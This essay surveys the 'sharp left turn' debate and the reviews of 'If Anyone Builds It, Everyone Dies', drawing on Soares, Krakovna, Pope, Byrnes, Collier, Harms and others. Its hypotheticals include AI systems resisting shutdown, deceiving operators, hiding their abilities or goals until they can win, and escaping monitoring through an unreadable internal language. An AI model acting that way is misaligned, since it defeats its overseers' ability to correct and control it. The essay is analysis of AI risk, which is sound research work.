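Soares also argues that falling into the well damages any alignment an AI had before. Most goals are easier to reach if nobody switches you off, so an AI that reasons well has grounds to resist shutdown, whatever habits its training gave it. He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose staff train AI systems to let certain characters remove them from games, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, so the staff conclude that alignment is easy. When one system then takes the sharp left turn, its training not to dismiss bad outcomes as unlikely still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts to deceive its operators when that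 is useful.

His model for this is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors with higher inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those who passed on more copies of their genes, either directly or through relatives. It worked by giving them hunger and sexual desire, since apes could not reason about genes. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their aim. They invented condoms and continued to enjoy food for its own sake.

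Some people reply to Soares that a larger organisation would have a slightly worse AI first, which would stop a small team's AI from running away with the future. He answers that natural selection also worked continuously, yet humans "sharply kinked" the curves for measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. A kink doesn't require a jump in level. The human kink is also sharp only on evolution's timescale, because people with roughly modern brains lived for about 100,000 years before any of them built an aeroplane. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* makes the related point that one project can gain a large strategic advantage without suddenly surging ahead.

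The turn doesn't require an AI to improve itself either, though feedback between AI and AI research could bring it sooner. Soares points out that humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own minds well enough to redesign them.

He calls the failure of alignment predictable but gives no date for it. He expects most sceptics to stay unconvinced until it is too late, because they have already seen most of the evidence that could have warned them. He also expects AI systems to keep improving on alignment tests before the turn, giving people false reassurance.

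By the rule used for the olympiad bet, an observation that two accounts predict equally well should not move anyone from one to the other. If Soares is right about what his account predicts, good scores on alignment tests are such an observation, which makes his account hard to test when testing it would be most useful. He names two things that could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermines the model, and seeing AI pass certain thresholds of capability without a turn. He can't say in advance which thresholds, but hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

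### Krakovna's list of claims

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and her colleagues later restated the argument as three claims:

1. Capabilities generalize far. An AI performs well in many domains for which nobody trained or adjusted it.
2. Alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition, so people need techniques of a different kind.
3. People cannot intervene. Either they don't notice, because the change is too fast or they aren't paying attention, or they notice but can't make enough progress on alignment in time.

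Krakovna and her colleagues add two optional claims to the claim about capabilities, each of which would increase the danger. The first is that abilities in different domains all generalize at the same time. The second is that they do so in a discrete phase transition, meaning an abrupt switch, instead of continuously. Krakovna and her colleagues are right to treat the abrupt switch as optional because, although Soares writes of capabilities leaping forward, his attractor argument concerns where an AI ends up and does not settle how long it takes to get there.

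Their mechanism for a rapid transition is a capability overhang. An AI improves continuously at many skills, but it can't make full use of them because it lacks one other skill. Then some input supplies what was missing. A simple way to write this is

$$C = \min(a, b),$$

where $a$ is the level of the AI's broad skills, $b$ is the level of the skill that limits their use, and $C$ is the capability it can actually show. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ start out equal, and that $a$ doubles every year while $b$ stands still. After three years $C$ has not changed, but $a$ is eight times as large as $b$. If $b$ then catches up in a day, $C$ rises eightfold in a day.

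Krakovna and her colleagues suggest several inputs that might do this. The AI might come to understand its own situation, including how its developers train and use it, and use that knowledge to plan. It might find a better way to learn from poor data. Or someone might explain to it a method of step-by-step reasoning that lets it do a week's thinking with the computing power it once needed for a day's.

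Under this mechanism, forecasters could know how big a jump might be without knowing when it will come. Measurements of $C$ alone would show a flat line and then a leap, but anyone who also measured $a$ would know that up to three years' worth of improvement was waiting. Developers can look for an overhang by giving an AI better tools, more memory or worked examples and measuring how much its performance improves, but this only works if they think of the right thing to supply.

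### Which claims survive smooth, slow or well-forecast growth

The table shows whether each claim could still be true if capability grew without a jump, if it took decades to reach the dangerous level, or if forecasters correctly predicted, years ahead, when it would reach that level.

| Claim | No jump | Decades of growth | Arrival dated years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize far | Yes | Yes | Yes |
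| They do so in all domains at once (optional) | Yes | Yes, if the domains improve together | Yes |
| They do so in a discrete transition (optional) | No, by definition | Yes, if slow growth leads up to a jump | Yes |
| Earlier alignment techniques fail | Yes, though partial failures may come first | Yes, though people have time to find others | Yes, unless the forecast also covers how they fail |
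| People don't notice | Yes, if growth is fast or the AI hides its abilities | Only if few people look or the AI hides its abilities | Unlikely, unless people ignore the forecast |
| People notice but can't fix it in time | Yes, if growth is fast | Only if the problem itself takes decades or rivals won't wait | Depends on how early the forecast comes |

Only the optional claim about a discrete transition needs a jump. The claim that people can't intervene is mostly about speed, because it depends on whether they have enough time to fix the problem. Soares regards alignment as a normal scientific problem, made trickier because people probably have to master it before they have spent long working with general AI. He is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody seems to be working on the hardest parts. In a follow-up essay, he reviews current research proposals to explain why he thinks the field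 neglects those parts.

A jump would still make things worse. *takes on takeoff* lists two further problems: research done before a discontinuity may not carry over to the systems after it, and early success may give people a false sense of security. According to *Continuity Assumptions*, without a jump some systems would be moderately general, or would try to deceive people and do it badly. A developer who tested for deception throughout training could catch these attempts, learn from them and slow down.

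A commenter on that essay imagines a new learning algorithm that takes an AI from a preschool child's level to superintelligence in 24 hours. The AI passes through every intermediate level, but too quickly for anyone to learn from them. The author replies that a developer who monitored training closely could still halt it at around human level. Another commenter objects that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at that point. All three describe capability growing without a jump, and they are arguing about how quickly people can notice and react.

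The commenter with the 24-hour example also thinks people would probably squander two years, but that thirty years would be very different. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, defends much of Soares's argument, yet expects the transition to be more gradual than a single training run. It might take a couple of years, and Byrnes too expects people to waste most of that time. Someone can therefore believe in the sharp left turn without expecting a jump.

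Whether two years would be enough depends partly on how much AI helps. Byrnes thinks researchers can count on tools that make them perhaps 50 percent more productive, but that a tenfold gain would require the kind of AI whose alignment is in question. Planning to have AI solve alignment would then be circular. But Anthropic's staff already report gains far above 50 percent. Their estimates come mostly from work on capabilities and may be too high, but they suggest that large gains can arrive before the turn, unless the turn has already begun.

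### Forecasting the date and forecasting the failure

A forecast of when a capability will arrive gives no information about how alignment will fail once the capability exists. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew when it would go off but badly underestimated its yield. Similarly, developers might use METR's trend to predict when an AI will first be able to do a month's work unaided, but they can't use it to predict whether that AI would hide its mistakes from them.

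Soares, by contrast, forecasts the failure but not when it will happen. Part of his forecast is specific enough to tell developers what to test. He expects that training an AI to accept shutdown will fail, while training it to form accurate beliefs will hold. The rest is the general claim that the AI's goals will not be those its developers intended.

Byrnes explains why more detail is hard to get with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings. Ev gives them a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar, checks that they behave sensibly in Africa 100,000 years ago, and comes back today. Ev finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger Ev gave them. Ev designed every drive but could not have foreseen these results, because people kept inventing new things to do.

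Forecasting a dangerous capability takes different evidence from forecasting how safeguards will fail, and people need both forecasts. If a company knows two years ahead that a dangerous capability is coming, but learns how its safeguards will fail only three months before the capability arrives, it has three months for work aimed at that failure. It can use the first 21 months for general preparation, such as building monitoring systems or agreeing on conditions for a pause.

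*Sharp Left Turn*, a forum essay by another defender of the argument, proposes a mechanism that would make the failure hard to see in advance. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Training rewards performance, so it favours any change that makes the network a more coherent and effective agent. The more coherent network may store its goals differently, and as long as it scores better, nothing in training pushes it to keep the old ones. This could happen gradually, as the more capable parts of the network take over, or suddenly, as in grokking. Its author admits to not having worked on the problem and not understanding it well.

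The comparison with grokking partly counts against the fear, because the hidden change in the network that learned to add remainders replaced memorised answers with the general rule the researchers wanted. But if Soares is right, the cases differ because the training examples were enough to pick out one simple rule for addition, while examples of good behaviour fit many possible goals.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how far alignment training generalizes. It tests training a model on documents meant to shape its alignment. The documents affected the model's behaviour in situations close to those in its training, but the effect faded as the tests moved further away. In realistic chats and tasks, a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. This supports the worry that alignment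 can be shallow, but it doesn't show capability generalizing while alignment fails. The misaligned documents had just as little lasting effect, and OpenAI describes these as early negative results for one method on one model.

### When smooth growth outruns control

A left turn is not the only way for safeguards to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability–control gap as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

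where control means the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt what AI does. The safeguards become inadequate when $G$ reaches some critical value. Since nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, the figures below are invented, with the critical value set at zero.

| Capability | Control | Gap now | When safeguards are inadequate |
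|---|---|---|---|
| 50, rising by 8 a year | 60, rising by 7 a year | −10, rising by 1 a year | After 10 years |
| 50, rising by 10 a year | 60, rising by 7 a year | −10, rising by 3 a year | After 3 years and 4 months |
| 60, rising by 7 a year | 50, rising by 8 a year | +10, falling by 1 a year | Now, and for the next 10 years |

Capability follows a straight line in every row. In the second row it outruns the safeguards in little more than three years, with no jump or kink, and anyone who knew the figures could have forecast the date. In the first row the gap widens for ten years before any safeguard becomes inadequate. In the last row the safeguards are inadequate even though the gap is shrinking. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove a breakdown, which also depends on how much margin the safeguards had at the start. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a single score can hide the failure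 of one critical safeguard behind improvements in others, and that even inadequate control is not yet a catastrophe.

They also compare the time between important changes in AI with the time people need to assess each change and respond. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a company would release two more models while it spent six months designing and testing a safeguard. This need not be a disaster, since existing restrictions might cover the new models and a company can delay a release if it is willing to wait.

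The same equation can describe Soares's scenario if control falls. Some safeguards depend on the AI's cooperation, such as asking it to report its own errors or to check the work of other AI systems. If its alignment failed, these safeguards could all fail together. If capability rises from 58 to 59 while control drops from 65 to 40, the gap jumps from −7 to +19. A company that watched only for jumps in capability would miss this.

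Behaviour can change abruptly even when its causes change smoothly. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports experiments on language models with about seven billion parameters, using a method that trains a model to prefer some answers to others. As one training setting was varied gradually, Mistral-7B's performance on logic tests changed sharply at some values. The results also depended on the random seed and on the path taken to reach a setting. Two other models did not show this sharp change in logic, and the tests measured a skill rather than a goal, so this is only indirect evidence about alignment. *Understanding AI from the Inside* draws the lesson that testing copies of a model saved partway through training gives limited assurance about the finished model.

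### Is human evolution a good model for AI?

Humans are the only known case of general intelligence emerging, and Soares's critics say it emerged for reasons that don't apply to AI. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that humans leapt ahead because culture got around a bottleneck in evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn dies with them, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes did.

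On this account, human brains improved smoothly, and progress sped up sharply when culture removed the bottleneck. AI developers have no bottleneck of that size to remove, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and use its results. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems gather their own training data, or if AI speeds up AI research, with a sharp upward kink around the time AI contributes more than people do. He expects this to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to navigate, since developers can experiment with both processes now.

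He also expects alignment techniques to survive such a takeoff. He lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no advance to conflict catastrophically with any technique. This is a good reason to think ordinary improvements won't break alignment, but it is weaker evidence about the sharp left turn, because Soares would say all eleven advances came before it.

Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thinks Pope has left out the important part of human progress. People pass ideas on, but they also judge which ones make sense and build on those they keep. This is how they got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains as their ancestors. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that public AI models could not yet do all of this by themselves to any significant degree, and reserves the term "sharp left turn" for the point when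 they can.

Byrnes noted at the time that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. The proofs of 2026 made that remark out of date, but they don't settle the larger question, because a computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof. An AI can therefore find out whether it is right without good judgement of its own. No such check exists for philosophy or military strategy, and METR found in November 2026 that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

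Other critics prefer a different biological analogy. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to the breeding of dogs, because in both cases people choose which behaviour to reward. Breeding gave dogs lower stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unprompted. Christiano has similarly argued that careful breeders who selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction would probably succeed across the present range of human ability, though the method might break down far beyond it. Training should do better than breeding in one respect, since it adjusts every parameter in response to each example, while a breeder must wait for a useful variation to appear.

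Defenders of Soares's argument answer that selection only shapes traits the selector can detect. Tigers can be bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. If developers test an AI's behaviour but can't see its goals, those goals may be as conspicuous to anyone who could see them as a tiger's coat is to us. The essay on breeding partly concedes this by imagining a superintelligent dog that loves its owners and replaces them with better ones.

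Language models also differ from apes in learning human concepts early. Apes had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could turn into a goal, whereas *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that AI systems learn from human text what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before developers try to instil them. This makes these concepts more likely to shape what AI systems want, although an AI can understand a concept without caring about it. Soares had anticipated this objection, writing that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that this is little reason to expect a cleverer chimpanzee to give up its hunger drive once it understood genetic fitness.

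Pope and others go further and argue that alignment should generalize better than capability, because it is easier to know what you want than how to get it. A person with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still be against making one. An AI that had learned human preferences could apply them to inventions nobody has thought of yet. Byrnes accepts this if the AI's motivation is robust, but doubts that the motivation would stay robust after the AI had changed its own ideas many times.

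Supervision is perhaps the most important difference between human evolution and AI development. Natural selection had no means of detecting that people had stopped trying to have as many children as possible, and Ev stayed away for 100,000 years. Developers can inspect an AI every day and retrain it or switch it off. Byrnes regards this as a serious point in the optimists' favour, but expects it to weaken once AI systems learn new things on their own faster than their supervisors can follow. Supervision would then fail because it was too slow, which could happen even if capability grew smoothly.

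## The dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: does having one try require a jump?

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares extended an argument Soares had made three years earlier by claiming that people will have no chance to learn from the mistake that matters most. "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test," they write. The real test is the first misaligned superintelligence (an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) able to take over the world. Developers can test and retrain weaker systems repeatedly, but the book argues that if this one has the wrong goals, everyone will die and nobody will be left to build a corrected version. They are so sure of failure that they want a worldwide halt to AI development, and would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

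Several reviewers objected that this assumes a jump in capability. The debate that followed brought the two sides closer together and showed that "continuous" could mean either smooth growth over time or a close resemblance between successive systems.

### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, makes the objection in most detail. Collier accepts that people would probably fail if they had only one shot, because solving a hard technical problem without learning from mistakes is almost impossible. But developers make mistakes with today's AI all the time, so the book's conclusion also depends on the claim that present systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach anyone how to align one. Most safety researchers instead expect AI to get smarter while staying similar enough to current systems for today's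 work to remain useful. Collier concludes that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

Collier also points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the abilities of a village idiot to those of Einstein, and that it has instead spent years in between. AI was arguably still in that range in November 2026, when even the best models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defends the book but concedes that this period is a major source of hope, because people can use such systems in alignment research. However, Mowshowitz expects the period to last years rather than decades.

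In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defends the book. Harms says that continuous growth need not be slow, since *AI 2027* forecasts an intelligence explosion by extending existing trends. Harms also says that Yudkowsky does not regard present work as irrelevant, but worries that it will be insufficient, because a team could learn a great deal from weaker systems and still not know enough.

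On this view, people have one try because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid spotted so late that engineers would have only one attempt to deflect it, even though they already knew a lot about spacecraft.

The asteroid comparison is slightly misleading. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). A commenter on that essay points out that an asteroid limits people to one try only because time is short. With enough warning, they could launch a mission, watch it fail and launch another. A hostile superintelligence would itself prevent a second attempt, even if people had spent fifty years building it.

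Harms agrees with Collier that gradual progress would help, much as a video-game player improves by fighting weak enemies before the final one. But Harms doesn't count this practice as a second try. If a weaker AI tries to take over and fails, its developers learn something useful but still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

### The claim that Collier kept

Collier replied in the comments under Harms's essay. She withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, which she now considered too extreme. But she still thought the book's story needs a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. Without one, she wrote, the case is "maybe plausible", but she could see no argument that it is certain.

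Part of her reason is that the one-try claim is true almost by definition, because it assumes a superintelligence that can take over the world. But nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to do that, and the threshold also depends on what people and other AI systems do to stop it. Stories of AI takeover often include new biological weapons, and biologists have told Collier that developing them would take many slow experiments in the real world. There could therefore be a wide range of AI systems that outperform human experts but could not defeat everyone, and what happened in that range would depend on how people responded.

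Harms then agreed that the book does not show extinction is certain, and would be surprised if a reader became as confident as Yudkowsky from the book alone.

If nobody knows where the dangerous level lies, people face a series of systems, any of which might be the one they can't recover from. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, describes the problem in roughly this way in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Let $r_i$ be the chance that the $i$th generation of AI causes an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through $n$ generations is then

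$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_n).$$

If five generations of AI each carry a 10 percent risk, the chance of survival is 59 percent. If growth is smoother, so that ten smaller steps cover the same ground at 5 percent each, the chance is 60 percent. Smaller steps help much more if people learn from each one. Suppose every step teaches developers enough to cut the next risk by a fifth. The chance of survival is then 71 percent with five large steps and 80 percent with ten small ones.

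Marks says that how much people learn depends on factors including how long they have with the weaker systems, whether they use that time well, and how much those systems resemble the stronger ones. The speed of progress affects how long they have, and Collier uses "continuity" to mean the resemblance. Marks expects preparation with weaker AI to lower the overall risk substantially, and thinks Yudkowsky has never properly explained why it wouldn't.

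### Is the book's fictional AI a jump?

The middle chapters of the book tell the story of an AI that takes over the world. According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares left out anything like an intelligence explosion until after the AI has won, to show that their argument doesn't need one. Collier reads the same story as a jump. A company in the story finds a new way to run its AI in parallel on a huge scale and leaves it thinking overnight. By Collier's account, the AI in effect wakes up wanting to escape and with the ability to do so, which no earlier model had.

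Another commenter under Harms's essay counts three technical advances in the book's story and says none is more surprising than advances that AI companies have already combined in one training run. The commenter compares them with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in which OpenAI trained its models to use tools such as web search, rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers, and used training data written by other AI models. The commenter concedes that the story is somewhat stranger than present trends suggest, perhaps at the 80th percentile.

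To call the fictional AI a jump, one has to say how long it took to arrive as well as how much better it is. The number of advances in a training run doesn't settle the question. Suppose that companies usually make three such advances a year, each worth four months of progress. A model that combines all three is exactly on trend if it appears a year after the previous model. If it appears only three months after, it is nine months ahead, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview.

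Collier's best evidence is how much the new AI in the book's story differs from earlier models, which is separate from how far ahead of them it is. As it accumulates thoughts about how to think, its thinking turns into something like a new language, which its developers' monitoring tools can't follow. It also deliberately changes itself during training to think better. Earlier models in the story had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and the company had contained them with what the book calls "clever tricks". Collier asks why the lessons from those models would be useless if the new one is just a stronger version of them. The book's answer is that an AI's abilities become deep while the tricks stay shallow, so the tricks must eventually fail. Collier objects that the book settles the question just by calling one deep and the other shallow.

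Monitoring can also fail without any gain in capability. A commenter on Harms's essay imagines an overseer with no sense of humour who reads everything an AI thinks. If the AI starts to use sarcasm, the overseer will misunderstand it, even though the AI is no better than before at any task. Two successive systems would then differ in a way that matters for safety, but a graph of capability would show nothing unusual.

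The story's conclusion may not depend on the jump either. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He doubts that a company would scale up parallel thinking so suddenly, because engineers usually test such methods in small steps. But he thinks things would probably have gone badly even with gradual scaling if the company was as incautious as he expects real companies to be.

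### When lessons carry over

Whether capability grows smoothly and whether earlier lessons still apply are separate questions. Chicago Pile-1 changed its behaviour abruptly, yet the physicists' readings from the smaller pile still applied because the same theory held on both sides of the threshold. Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of a lesson that fails to carry over even without a jump in ability. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because the larger sum makes stealing worthwhile even if the borrower is no cleverer than before.

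An AI that is too weak to defeat its developers has reason to behave well whatever its goals, so its good behaviour is evidence only of how it acts when it can't win. This problem arises when the AI comes to believe it could win, whether its abilities took a day or thirty years to reach that point.

Yudkowsky complains that AI safety researchers hear "one try" as a claim that a superintelligence would win instantly, or that nobody can learn anything from earlier AI. The essay uses cases from engineering and war to show that having only one try requires neither. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up during an eleven-month flight. The probe's path to Mars was continuous. NASA had flown earlier probes, understood the physics and could test equipment on the ground, but it could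 not reproduce eleven months in space.

The loss of the Viking 1 lander shows that even a system for correcting mistakes can fail. Engineers could send the lander new software by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. Developers might likewise plan to retrain a superintelligence if it misbehaves, or to have other AI systems police it. Yudkowsky replies that they would have only one try at making such a plan work.

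These cases show that people can fail in one try despite a lot of relevant experience, but not how often they do. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the mistake. Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany avoided in 1940 by attacking through the Ardennes forest. France had one try at defending itself, but as a commenter on the essay notes, Germany also had one try at its plan, which worked. We can therefore infer very little about people's chance of success from the fact that they have only one try.

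Developers' chance of succeeding in one try depends on how many things could go wrong and how many of these they can find beforehand. Suppose a superintelligence could have $n$ independent fatal flaws, and that developers find and fix each one with probability $q$ while working on weaker AI. The chance that no flaw remains is $q^n$, the same formula as for a model's score when it must get every part of an answer right.

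| Chance of fixing each flaw beforehand | 5 possible flaws | 20 possible flaws | 100 possible flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | One in a million | Practically none |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | One in 38,000 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If earlier work has a 90 percent chance of fixing each of 20 possible flaws, it is far from irrelevant, but the superintelligence will still be safe only about one time in eight. If the chance is 99 percent, the superintelligence will probably be safe. The formula is too simple, and its estimate could be too low or too high. A good theory of how AI systems acquire their goals might remove many flaws at once. But an AI that misbehaves only when it can win has a flaw that no ordinary test of its behaviour will find. For that flaw $q$ is close to zero, and so is the whole product. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay places most of their remaining hope in tools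 for examining the inner workings of AI, since these might reveal such a flaw before the AI could act on it.

A jump lowers $q$ if it makes the dangerous system less like anything developers have studied. Fast growth lowers it too, by leaving less time to find and fix flaws. But $q$ can be too low without a jump or fast growth, and nobody has a good way to measure $q$.

Critics had long suspected that Yudkowsky's one-try claim obscured this question. Christiano wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky often slides between two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing about it beforehand. Defenders say Yudkowsky has always meant that people won't learn enough. The 2026 essay clearly rejects the claim that people can learn nothing, which removes one source of confusion. A commenter on the essay observes that the remaining disagreement is about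 how much of what people learn from weaker AI carries over to stronger AI, and that historical comparisons can't settle it.

### Certain doom or serious risk

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, made a version of Collier's objection in a short review on Twitter. According to Mowshowitz, MacAskill claims that the book relies on a discontinuity in capability, and that the halt it proposes is unlikely to happen and distracts from other measures. Mowshowitz replies that a story can contain a mild jump without the argument needing one. He adds that today's supposedly slow progress is so fast that people will in effect get only one shot, even though they are seeing plenty of warning signs first.

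MIRI's Rob Bensinger answered in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), repeating that present work is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill responded in the comments that insufficiency is a matter of degree. He argued that AI of roughly human ability might help with alignment research, and that developers might gain time by restricting what a misaligned AI can do or by making deals with it. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all of this together would be too little, and that only a global moratorium would make any difference.

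MacAskill has these doubts even though he expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, which he calls the key challenge in the same comment. His best guess is that fully automated research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to much larger explosions. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is between 1 and 40 percent, and has put his own estimate at 1 to 10 percent. But Harms thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome even if capability grows relatively slowly. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is and how well people will prepare.

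In his review of the book, Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone. He objects to the broader claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares state or imply, that it would do so whenever and however it is built. To support that claim, they need to show that nothing that changes before superintelligence is built will matter. By then, people may have used powerful AI for years. Researchers may have much more practice in getting AI to do what they want, and may have seen it do obviously harmful things. Shlegeris thinks the years before superintelligence offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that the book barely discusses them.

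This objection requires only that some useful AI exist before the dangerous kind, for long enough to help, and not that growth be smooth. That has partly happened, since AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. But faster research also brings the dangerous systems closer. A commenter on Shlegeris's review describes the hope as getting from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, and thinks people should be very worried about any plan that depends on it.

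Near-certainty of catastrophe requires much stronger evidence than serious risk does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lessons from weaker AI will carry over well, and that people would then succeed 80 percent of the time. Even if failure is certain when the lessons don't carry over, the chance of catastrophe is at most 84 percent. To be 99 percent sure of catastrophe, this person would have to think the chance that the lessons carry over is no more than 1.25 percent.

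A radical jump would be one good reason to choose such a low number, so Collier is right that it would make the case for certainty much easier, but it is not the only possible reason. Someone who expects perfectly smooth progress might be just as sure that AI systems will hide their goals until they can win, and that no tool will reveal them. That person would need strong evidence for both beliefs, and the fact that failure is irreversible is not evidence for either. A jump would not make catastrophe certain by itself, because developers might still succeed with an unfamiliar system.

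It takes much less to show that the risk is serious. If the lessons are as likely to carry over as not, the same assumptions give a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. Even with a 90 percent chance that they carry over, and a 95 percent chance of success if they do, the risk is still more than 14 percent. Bensinger makes a similar argument against optimists. He says so many things must go right that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident they all will, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill replies that a 10 percent chance of ruin is not what the book argues for.

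In a later exchange, Bensinger told Shlegeris that whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or close to certain matters far less for policy than whether governments should be able to slow or halt AI. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build the book around the stronger claim, so reviewers could fairly judge it on that. The size of the risk does affect what people should do. Smaller measures are almost worthless if catastrophe is nearly certain without a halt, but many are worth taking together if the risk is anywhere in MacAskill's range. He calls this approach "everything and the kitchen sink" and includes ways to slow an intelligence explosion.
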